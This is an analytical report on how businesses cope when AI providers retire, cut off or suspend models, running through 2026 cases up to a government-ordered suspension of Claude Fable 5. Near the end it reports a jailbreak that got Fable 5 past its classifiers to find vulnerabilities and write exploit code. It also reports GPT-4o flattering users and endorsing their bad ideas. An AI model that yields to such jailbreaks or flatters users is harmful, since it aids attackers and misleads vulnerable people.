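The cost of switching models recurs even without an emergency. Since Anthropic's models last about a year, a customer like Redmarsh would spend around $60,000 a year on switching, compared with $96,000 on the model itself. Redmarsh would complain about this, but it is an ordinary business expense, like replacing laptops.

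### Agents and stored memory

An agent depends on more of the provider's system than a single prompt does. In September 2026 Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity agent, which writes code and manages files, and gave users 18 days before shutting down the old one. Customers who read only the agent's final answer just had to change the agent's name. Those who ran its tools on their own machines had to update their software to handle new commands, or the agent would stop working. The old agent edited a file by rewriting all of it, while the new one replaces a range of lines. Both versions were previews, which providers change more freely than finished products.

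Memory seems to tie a business to its provider more strongly when the provider holds the only copy. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists accumulated conversation history among the things that are hard to move between providers, along with integrations, prompt libraries and tests tuned to one model's behavior. If Redmarsh keeps the record of each negotiation on its own computers, it can send the whole record to any model.

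*Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* tested what it costs to send a long history to a model. Providers store already processed text in a cache and charge much less to read it again. The experiment sent the same history to a DeepSeek model with the text in its cache and to a Qwen model without it, twenty times at each of three lengths. At 100,000 tokens, Qwen's price for new text was about 20 times DeepSeek's price for cached text. But sending the history to Qwen cost 44 to 47 percent less than sending it to DeepSeek without the cache. A customer who switches therefore loses the cache discount but can begin to earn it again with the new provider.

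Sending its agent's histories to a rival model would cost Redmarsh very little. If the agent were following 400 negotiations, each with 100,000 tokens of history, the transfer would cost $120 at $3 per million tokens. The danger is that each history includes the old model's summaries and judgments, so the new model would start from any mistakes in them. If the old model was deceptive, Redmarsh would have to decide which of that model's notes to throw away.

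A firm that keeps its prompts and tests on the provider's platform has a harder time replacing a model. OpenAI set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its prompt storage and its testing service, and existing tests became read-only a month earlier. A customer that used both and relied on GPT-5 faced that deadline less than two weeks before it lost the model.

### What happens when providers retire models

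On June 11, 2026, OpenAI told customers that it would shut down GPT-5 and the older reasoning model o3 in its API on December 11, giving the six months' notice it promises for generally available models. It named a replacement for each and said that fine-tuned versions would shut down the same day. OpenAI's list doesn't compare prices, so customers have to check them.

The recommended replacement for GPT-5 kept changing. In June it was GPT-5.5, according to *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. By early August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol, and by mid-November the recommendation was GPT-6.1 Sol. A newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had come out on November 17, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. A firm that moved in June would have spent its testing budget on a model that OpenAI no longer recommended two months later,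 while one that waited until November could move straight to a much newer model but had only a few weeks to test it.

OpenAI sometimes gives less notice. In October it gave three months' notice for several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, the minimum it promises for specialized variants, without explaining the shorter period. It also tells developers that in some cases they may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. Harrow, the accounting software company, could afford this option. If OpenAI also offered it when withdrawing a model for safety, the largest customers could keep using the faulty model.

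The notice Anthropic gives before retiring a model has fallen close to its promised minimum of 60 days. Customers using Claude 2 had six months in 2025, but each of the six announcements from December 2025 to November 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It lists drawbacks, including that users who value a particular model lose access to it, and says it hopes to make old models available again at some point.

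Google now sends requests for a retired model to its successor. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and on October 8 announced that it had deprecated the model and was routing requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The announcement came eight weeks after the release, so some businesses may have only just finished testing 3.7 Flash.

Google's notices about its older Gemini 2.5 models were more confusing. In June, its *Gemini deprecations* gave October 16 as the earliest possible shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On September 18, Google said that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would continue until further notice, but only for people who had already used them. On November 2 it deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements. From December 1, Google would send requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash and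 bill them at the newer model's rates. Google's cloud business sells the same models on separate retirement schedules. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer asked why that model had a retirement date on one Google service but not on the other.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promised notice | Six months, or three for specialized variants | 60 days | "Advance notice" |
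| Recent example | GPT-5, six months | Claude Opus 4.5, 60 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 days |
| Requests after the date | Fail | Fail | Go to the successor |

Rerouting keeps Redmarsh in business on the day of the withdrawal, but its reviews now come from a model its lawyers haven't tested, and its engineers get no error message to alert them. Some requests fail anyway, because Google changed the rules for tool calls and removed several settings between Gemini 2.5 and 3.8. If a provider had a safe older model to fall back on, rerouting could also soften a withdrawal made for safety reasons. Most customers would get somewhat worse answers instead of an outage, so they would have less reason to complain.

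The developers in these threads asked for clarification or grumbled, as the earlier calculation predicted for a retirement with notice. But a retirement is the easiest kind of withdrawal to accept, because the provider chooses it, sells the replacement, and leaves the old model running while customers test.

### Where customers go

Data on actual use can show whether customers treat models as interchangeable. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected the daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and looked at what happened when a major new model came out. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of foundation model that handles text.)

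Customers adopted each new model within weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while use of rivals from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek didn't visibly change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users without an obvious drop in the use of other models. Customers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and without extended reasoning scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9. Fradkin suggests that the benchmark may miss something customers value, or that coding tools may work better with Claude.

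He warns that other events in the same weeks could have affected the results, and that a new model may have drawn new users to OpenRouter. The results are also hard to apply to withdrawals, which remove an option rather than add one. Claude users who moved to a newer Claude chose the nearest substitute. If Anthropic left the market, they would have to choose a model they had so far passed over, and these data can't show how well it would serve them.

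Fradkin also found that four popular apps, including the coding tools Cline and Roo Code, each used a mix of models. This doesn't necessarily mean that each user has a fallback, since an app's total combines many users, who may each rely on one model.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) looks more closely at individual firms, using a fuller set of OpenRouter data and records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for July 2023 to June 2025. (Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin also has a post at Amazon.) The share of firms that used more than one model in a given month grew from about 25 percent to about 50 percent. But most of these firms sent over 90 percent of their traffic to a single model, and the researchers think they were mostly experimenting.

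Azure's records probably miss some fallbacks, because Azure didn't sell Anthropic's models in that period. A firm that bought GPT-4o from Azure and Claude from Amazon would look as if it used one model. The records can also overcount fallbacks, since a firm using a large and a small OpenAI model would count as having two, although losing OpenAI would take away both.

The same study found that a leading model usually kept first place on OpenRouter for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. So customers do switch, at least when something better appears, but they respond less to price. Among companies hosting the same model, the study estimated that a 10 percent price cut increased use by slightly more than 10 percent. The increase would be much larger if customers readily changed hosts to get a lower price. The researchers call the estimate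 preliminary and say they couldn't fully rule out that demand was affecting prices.

Open-weight models are a better test of how hard switching is, because customers could save a lot by moving to them. Demirer and colleagues found that they were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet their share of tokens never reached 30 percent. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites a similar result, that closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens from May to September 2025 at around six times the price of open-weight models. (The prices it quotes, $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens, differ by a factor of about eight.) The paper treats this as a sign of switching costs, but predicts that customers will move if the savings become large enough.

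Firms may stay with closed models because of switching costs, or because those models are better at things benchmarks don't measure. If a model is withdrawn, a firm that faced only switching costs has little reason to lobby once it has moved, but a firm that lost a better product still has a reason because the loss continues.

But many customers don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the benchmark score of the model that handled them, and found that even at the 90th percentile, the model was well below the top. Programmers used models close to the frontier, while people doing translation or role-play used much weaker ones. A translation service could probably replace its model more easily than Redmarsh could.

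Surveys of large companies suggest the same. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that 11 percent of enterprise teams changed model providers in the past year, while 66 percent moved to a newer model from a provider they already had. The figures probably come from a survey run by an investor in AI companies, which would have an interest in showing that customers are loyal. The paper also reports that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on models rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50 to 27 percent. It reconciles this shift with the low rate of switching by arguing that companies add providers more often than they replace them. If so, many companies already have a contract with a second provider and can skip the slowest step on Redmarsh's list.

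### Do the routing data flatter the case for switching?

OpenRouter sells easy switching between models, so its customers may be the firms that find switching easiest. Demirer and colleagues describe them as disproportionately young start-ups, although *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, calls them representative of how people use models. Programming accounts for nearly half of recent traffic. Fradkin notes that some of the biggest apps, including Cursor, don't seem to use OpenRouter. Redmarsh, which connects directly to its provider, wouldn't appear in OpenRouter's data either.

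The objection is right about cost. OpenRouter's customers have already dealt with request formats, and many have no lawyers to retest the output and no clients who insist on a security review. We can therefore learn almost nothing from their behavior about the steps that account for most of Redmarsh's costs.

If customers who can change models by editing one line still go from one Claude model to the next, firms that face more obstacles are unlikely to switch providers more often. The Azure records, which probably cover more established companies, show the same concentration on one model. The switching data are therefore most useful as an upper limit on how much firms switch in ordinary times. They are a poor guide to what would happen in an emergency, when a firm that has never wanted to switch suddenly has to.

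### Outages

An outage resembles an emergency suspension in that the model becomes unavailable without notice, but customers expect it back within hours. OpenRouter lets developers name a fallback model in advance, so some traffic can move to a rival automatically.

A useful test would compare rivals' traffic during an outage with their traffic in the same hours a week earlier. Fradkin's daily totals are too coarse for this, since a two-hour outage would barely show in them. OpenRouter's traffic would also overstate how much customers switch, because so many of its customers can easily set up a fallback.

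A small response wouldn't prove that firms were locked in, either. Suppose Redmarsh loses its model for three hours on a weekday. Redmarsh earns about $2,500 an hour, so waiting would cost at most $7,500, and less if it catches up in the evening. Instead, it could send the thirty leases that arrive in that time to a rival's model that its lawyers have never tested. If that model's extra mistakes led to a $300,000 claim once in every thousand leases, the expected cost would be $9,000. Redmarsh would do better to wait, even if it could switch permanently to the rival within three weeks.

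Rivals might also lack the capacity to serve the extra customers. OpenRouter's traffic grew from around 50 billion to over 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025, and its providers handled the increase. But that growth took three months, and a withdrawal would move the traffic in a day. Providers have been short of capacity. When Google closed the Gemini 2.5 models to new users, it said it wanted to maintain enough capacity for existing and new applications. A provider rationing its own older models would struggle to take in a large competitor's customers all at once.

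## When a provider cuts off developers

A business can wait out an outage, but a cutoff lasts until the provider reverses it, which protest sometimes persuades it to do. Technology companies had cut off developers many times before anyone sold access to a foundation model, and two disputes from 2023 show what developers and users could win by protesting.

### Twitter and Reddit

On January 12, 2023, several popular apps for reading Twitter, including Tweetbot and Twitterrific, stopped working without warning. Small companies had built the apps on Twitter's API and sold subscriptions to them. For days the developers didn't know whether Twitter had cut them off deliberately. Twitter then said it was enforcing long-standing rules, and two days later it added a rule against apps that substitute for its own. The developers and many of their users complained, but Twitter never let the apps back.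 Tapbots, which made Tweetbot, released a similar app for the rival network Mastodon before the end of the month.

In February Twitter gave a week's notice that it would end free access to the API. Researchers, hobbyists and public agencies used it, and this time the company partly backed down. It postponed the deadline and kept a small free tier for programs that only post, but charged other users $100 a month or far more. New York's transit authority, which said that Twitter wanted $50,000 a month, stopped posting service alerts there in late April. Within a week Twitter restored free access for public bodies that post transport, weather and emergency notices. Researchers had also protested, but they didn't get their old access back.

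Reddit's fight with developers was much bigger. At the end of May 2023, Christian Selig, who ran Apollo, an iPhone app for reading Reddit, announced that Reddit would charge him $0.24 per thousand API requests from July 1. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so he would owe about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year. On June 12, volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 of Reddit's discussion communities to the public in protest, most for 48 hours.

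Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told his staff that the protest would pass and had not significantly affected revenue. The protest had an announced end, which made it easy to wait out. When some communities stayed closed, Reddit warned the moderators that it could replace them, and most reopened. The company exempted noncommercial apps for people with disabilities and the tools that moderators use from its API fees. It didn't lower the fees for other apps, and Apollo shut down on June 30.

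Neither company lost much by cutting the apps off, because the apps didn't show its advertisements. A model provider that cuts off a developer loses a paying customer, so it might give in more easily.

### Cutoffs between AI companies

In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the Claude capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* links the decision to reports that OpenAI was exploring a purchase of Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was also short of computing power.

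Windsurf complained publicly while looking for substitutes. It bought Claude capacity from other hosts, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. In July, OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf fell through. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the company and announced that the tool had full access to Claude again. Access apparently returned because the buyer changed, not because of Windsurf's six weeks of complaints.

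Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself that August. According to the newsletter AI Central, Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI's employees were using Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch, and its terms forbid customers to build competing systems. Benchmarking was probably not the whole reason, because Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarks and safety tests. OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. OpenAI had its own models to work with and didn't press the matter much further, and the cutoff stayed in place.

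A dispute over Claude subscriptions in 2026 involved many more people. Anthropic's monthly plans let programmers use its own coding tool, Claude Code, heavily for a flat price. A customer who ran an agent all day on a $200 plan could get far more than $200 worth of answers at API prices. Independent tools such as OpenCode let their users draw on these plans too, by sending requests that looked as if they came from Claude Code. Anthropic blocked the practice in January, and in April it stopped letting subscriptions cover independent tools, including the popular agent program OpenClaw. Users could still run Claude through these tools, but they had to pay for what they used. Programmers objected angrily on social media. OpenClaw's creator said he had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and had won a week's delay.

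### GPT-4o goes, returns and goes again

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warm manner, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. He later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

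This protest worked faster than any other described here, but OpenAI gave up very little. The model was still running for API customers, so the company only had to put it back on a menu, which it did for paying users. Downstream businesses took no part in the protest because they had never lost access.

GPT-4o was also criticized for flattering users. In April 2025 OpenAI undid an update to the model within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Hardly anyone fought that withdrawal, which brought back the version users had liked the week before. By August OpenAI had corrected the update, but critics still thought the model was too eager to please, and later that year families sued the company, claiming that the model had encouraged suicide and delusions. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August to simplify the menu, not to protect anyone. Still, the protest restored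 a model that some people considered harmful, and the users most attached to it were probably among those most at risk.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving only 15 days' notice. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could mean several hundred thousand people. About 20,000 people signed a petition against the removal. OpenAI went ahead, but let companies on its business plans keep GPT-4o in their customized versions of ChatGPT until April 3.

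The first protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. In that time OpenAI made its newer models warmer, partly in response to the complaints, and most of GPT-4o's users moved to them.

### Cursor

Cursor, a code editor made by the start-up Anysphere, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. AI Central puts its annualized revenue at roughly $4 billion by the summer of 2026, up from $1 billion a year earlier. In June SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in stock, and the purchase closed on August 14. SpaceX already owned xAI, which develops the Grok models, so one of OpenAI's large customers now belonged to a rival.

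Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28. It proposed to stop supplying Cursor on November 12, the latest date the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying any future models in the meantime, including Astra, which was about to come out. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, would respect its terms of service, because Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central, he acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data, and called this standard in the industry.

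Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, responded the same day. He wrote that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business", but added that OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Within hours, Anthropic offered to help fill the gap. The Star's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company planned to add computing power for Claude in Cursor. Like OpenAI, Anthropic competed with SpaceX's AI business, but it also had a partnership with SpaceX.

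Cursor would have managed without OpenAI. Its users could still choose Grok, Claude and Gemini models, as the technology site tbreak pointed out, and the company had developed its own coding model, Composer 2.5. Programmers who still wanted OpenAI's models could have connected their own OpenAI accounts at standard prices or gone through a cloud company such as Microsoft, but they would have lost the convenience of a single subscription.

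European law would have given Cursor's users little help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), since September 2025 cloud customers in the EU have been able to switch providers on two months' notice and move their data within 30 days. Nobody has settled whether a model's API counts as a cloud service under those rules. Even if it does, the rules help customers who want to switch and wouldn't do much for those whose provider cuts them off. Cursor's users got about 75 days' notice only because of a contract they had never seen.

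On November 12 OpenAI extended the supply instead of ending it and, according to the French technology site Clubic, set no new deadline. SpaceX renamed Cursor as Grok Build on November 30. On December 2 the two companies announced an agreement that kept OpenAI's models in the product and added the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, so SpaceX had access to more OpenAI models than Cursor had before the August notice. The agreement also contains stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

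### Why OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI has given only a partial explanation. It said "important technical progress" by the two companies' teams allowed it to keep its models in a tool that developers use every day (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Four causes seem possible, and more than one may have mattered.

Of the four causes, pressure from developers has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI said in August that developers would suffer most from its decision, and it clearly cared what they thought. But there is no sign of an organized campaign, and a programmer with an OpenAI account could have kept using the models anyway. The timing doesn't fit either. Complaints about GPT-4o worked within a day or so, while this reversal took three months and came after the contractual deadline.

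**Revenue.** Clubic repeats TechCrunch's conjecture that OpenAI, which wants to raise its revenue before going public, did not want to abandon a popular coding tool. The amount at stake was probably modest. If Cursor spent half of its $4 billion on models and 5 percent of that went to OpenAI, OpenAI would lose $100 million a year, a small part of sales that run to tens of billions. (Traffic is a rough guide to spending, since one model can cost many times as much as another.) The potential loss would be larger if OpenAI expected Astra to win a bigger share of Cursor's users, and some of the lost business would have gone to Anthropic.

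OpenAI's notice of cancellation may have been part of bargaining between two large companies. Its contract allowed it to cancel only during a limited period after Cursor changed hands. If it had let that period pass, it would have been supplying a rival's subsidiary on terms written for an independent start-up. Giving notice let it negotiate without losing the option to cancel, and the extension on the day of the deadline is what one would expect if the two sides were close to a deal. This is an inference from the contract and the dates, and neither company has confirmed it.

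TechCrunch also guesses that SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI in a product it had just bought for $60 billion, and that it might like OpenAI to rent its data centers. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* gives the reported price of two such arrangements as $1.25 billion a month for Anthropic and $920 million a month for Google. If OpenAI rented a tenth as much as Anthropic, it would pay SpaceX $1.5 billion a year, about fifteen times the Cursor revenue estimated above. The chance of winning such a customer would have given SpaceX a good reason to accept stricter terms. Clubic stresses that nothing confirms any of this.

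OpenAI attributes the reversal to new safeguards, which fits the complaint it made in August. If OpenAI feared that SpaceX would train Grok on its models' answers, a better way to detect or prevent this would remove the fear. But OpenAI hasn't said what the safeguards are, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether they would stop a determined rival. Having just reversed a decision it made on principle, OpenAI would also want to be able to say that the facts had changed.

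The most likely explanation combines the last two. SpaceX accepted restrictions it had not accepted in August, and OpenAI, which gained little from the cutoff itself, took the deal. The commercial reasons may have made both sides more willing. Unlike the victim of a hold-up, Cursor could leave fairly easily. OpenAI still obtained stricter terms, but it had to supply its best models in return.

### The cases compared

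| Case | Notice | Who depended on it | Protest | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter's third-party apps, 2023 | None | A few small companies and their users | Complaints online | Held |
| Twitter's free API, 2023 | One week, then postponed | Researchers, hobbyists, public agencies | Public objections; a transit authority stopped posting | Mostly held; small free tier, public alerts exempted |
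| Reddit's API prices, 2023 | About a month from the price to the charges | App developers, their users, moderators | More than 8,000 communities closed | Held; accessibility apps and moderators' tools exempted |
| Windsurf, 2025 | Under five days | A coding company and its users | Public complaint by its chief executive | Held until the buyer changed |
| OpenAI's access to Claude, 2025 | None known | A rival's staff | A short statement | Held, with access for benchmarks and safety tests |
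| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | Attached ChatGPT users | A flood of complaints | Reversed within days for paying users |
| Independent tools on Claude subscriptions, 2026 | None in January, short in April | Programmers using those tools | Angry posts | Held after a week's delay; metered use allowed |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | 0.1 percent of users a day | Petition with about 20,000 names | Held |
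| Cursor, 2026 | About 75 days | A company with $4 billion in revenue, and its users | Objection by its chief executive | Extended, then reversed under new terms |

The size of the protest doesn't explain the outcomes. The largest, at Reddit, did not change the price, while Cursor's users kept OpenAI's models with little protest.

The provider's purpose explains more. A provider gives in when it can still get most of what it wanted from the cutoff. Reddit wanted payment for its API, so it could not satisfy Selig without giving that up. It could exempt an app for blind users, which would never have paid much. Twitter could likewise exempt a transit authority. Anthropic wanted heavy users to pay for their computing, and exempting OpenClaw would have defeated that purpose. In August 2025, OpenAI could return GPT-4o to a menu and still sell GPT-5 to everyone. With Cursor, OpenAI wanted assurance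 about how a rival would use its models, which SpaceX could supply.

One weakness of this explanation is that it is easy to infer a provider's purpose from the outcome. If Reddit had halved its price for Apollo, we might now say that it only wanted some payment. This is less of a problem for Reddit and OpenAI, which stated their purposes before the outcomes were known, but Twitter barely explained itself. The table also covers only famous cases. If a provider closed Redmarsh's account, no rival would announce extra capacity for it and no newspaper would report on the approaching deadline, so small firms probably win reversals much less often than the table suggests.

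Having alternatives seems to have helped Cursor in the negotiation, since OpenAI could threaten only 5 percent of its traffic. It also gave Cursor little need to rally its users. Windsurf depended more heavily on Claude, and its complaint achieved nothing. This partly supports the view that firms dependent on a provider are too weak to resist it, while firms that can switch don't need to resist.

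A provider that withdraws a model because it is dangerous would defeat its purpose by giving customers the model back. On this evidence, customers' complaints alone probably wouldn't change its mind if it were sure of the danger. But they might well win a postponement, or an exception for some customers. OpenClaw's users got a week, Cursor's got an open-ended extension, and business customers kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for seven weeks after everyone else lost it there.

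Cases where the danger is uncertain are more worrying. A provider that has only a disputed test result, and could restore the model with almost no effort or expense, is in a position close to OpenAI's in August 2025, when the company gave in and restored GPT-4o within about a day.

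## The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5

The companies in those disputes could end them by reversing their own decisions. In June 2026, the United States government made the decision instead of the provider. It restricted Anthropic's two newest models because of a test result that Anthropic disputed, and Anthropic had to switch both off. This is the closest real case to the order that shuts down Redmarsh's model, and both orders came on a Friday.

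### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and block the ones that look dangerous. When they block a question about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

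Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that the technique got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, two people familiar with Amazon told Fortune (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

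The withdrawal began with complaints from businesses. Amazon's motives are hard to determine because it is Anthropic's investor, reseller and competitor. It may have wanted only to have the model fixed. Still, the first companies to contact the government about Fable 5 were reporting a danger in it, and at least one of them stood to lose money if the model was withdrawn.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was that "this is not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026), but a source close to the company said the company never refused to resolve the problem. By Anthropic's account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down.

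The written order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a license. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the letter mentioned the risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models. The letter didn't mention Amazon's jailbreak in any detail, and Anthropic had to infer that it was the cause.

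Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The notice appeared on its status page at 8:50 p.m. Washington time, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026).

### What customers saw

IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud business told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, and that they could keep using the other Claude models "in full confidence". GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on the day of release. It removed the model, apologized and listed the Claude models that still worked.

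Other products handled the loss differently:

- **GitLab**, a platform for software developers, had listed Fable 5 as an option in its chat assistant. Anyone who chose it got an error. In GitLab's *Duo* (2026), the company's engineers rated the incident severity 3, deleted the model from the service and told users to pick another one.
- **Notion**, which makes software for notes and documents, moved customers' agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 without waiting for them to choose. The copy of its notice in Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) classes the incident as minor, though it lasted almost 19 days.
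- **Netlify**, a web-hosting company, warned that requests for Fable 5 through its gateway were failing. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, while the model was still off, as Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows.
- **Cursor** gave at least one customer its own model, Composer 2.5, when he selected Fable. He took this for a bug and reported it on the company's forum.

These notices contain no sign of lost revenue, broken contracts or idle staff. That is weak evidence, since a company would be very unlikely to announce such losses on a status page. The companies that publish status pages also tend to be large and offer several models, and a firm like Redmarsh might have suffered losses that weekend without anyone recording them. But the notices show that a substitute was easy to find, and for most users it was the model they had been using on Monday.

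Three days is too short a time to become dependent on a model. By the earlier estimate, Redmarsh's lawyers need 200 hours to test a new model on old leases. Five lawyers who did nothing else would still have been testing Fable 5 when Anthropic switched it off, and Redmarsh's real reviews would still have been running on the old model. If Redmarsh had moved its reviews to Fable 5 on the first day, before testing it, its loss under the formula would be little more than the cost of the extra checking that an older model needs. At the $2,000 a week assumed earlier for such a substitute, that is about $5,000 for the whole suspension, compared with $324,000 for the sudden loss of a model it had spent a year building on.

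The serious losses probably fell on members of Project Glasswing, who had no public substitute for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described allied countries' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss" but gave no examples or cost.

There is less evidence of firms moving to a rival. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought OpenAI was gaining users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. But Willison (2026) wrote this on July 12, after Fable had returned, when the uncertainty was partly about whether Anthropic's subscriptions would keep including it. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was not yet on general sale when the suspension ended, because the government had asked OpenAI to restrict it, so customers who left Anthropic for OpenAI in June could move only to a weaker model.

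### The open letter

By Sunday, June 14, two days after the order, a group of security professionals had written to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift it. Alex Stamos, chief product officer at the security company Corridor and a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, and SC Media later counted 126. The signatories included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The chief executive of the security company Sophos, Zoom's head of security, a vice president at Adobe, and engineers or researchers at Google and Nvidia all signed.

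The letter argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. It said the jailbreak only let people review code for security problems, which defenders do every day, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi 2.7 could do the same. The signatories wanted the government to base regulation on scientific evidence, follow a democratic process, and restrict models only as far as public safety required.

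If several other models could do what alarmed the White House, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers or to hurt defenders, who could use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 instead. Yet the letter also said that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security start-up Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". He also pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, criticized some of the signatories for playing down abilities that they had earlier called a threat.

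A more careful version of the argument would be coherent. Fable 5 could be no better than its rivals at the particular task in Amazon's report and still be a better model for most other work. The ban would then have removed a small danger and caused a moderate loss. GitHub's tests fit this version, since Fable 5 finished comparable coding work with fewer tool calls and fewer tokens than earlier Opus models. But this version concerns programming in general, and the letter was about security. According to the letter, as reported in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers were so strict about security questions that they had become a joke among security professionals on launch day. Many of the signatories' own questions would therefore have gone to Opus 4.8 anyway.

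The argument is also weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic wrote that this model can find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model". The signatories asked the government to lift the restrictions on both models.

It is unclear how far the letter expressed the views of dependent customers. The signatories understood the technical dispute, and some, including Stamos, worked for companies that sell security products. They said more about the country's defenses than about their own sales. Still, they organized within a weekend over a model that had been on sale for three days, and the public on the other side produced nothing comparable. Olson's account of small and large groups would predict this, although he would have expected the small group to have more to lose.

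### How the models came back

Anthropic's staff were due to meet Commerce officials on Monday, June 15, and the two sides continued to talk daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies on an attached list, including their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) noted that the letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

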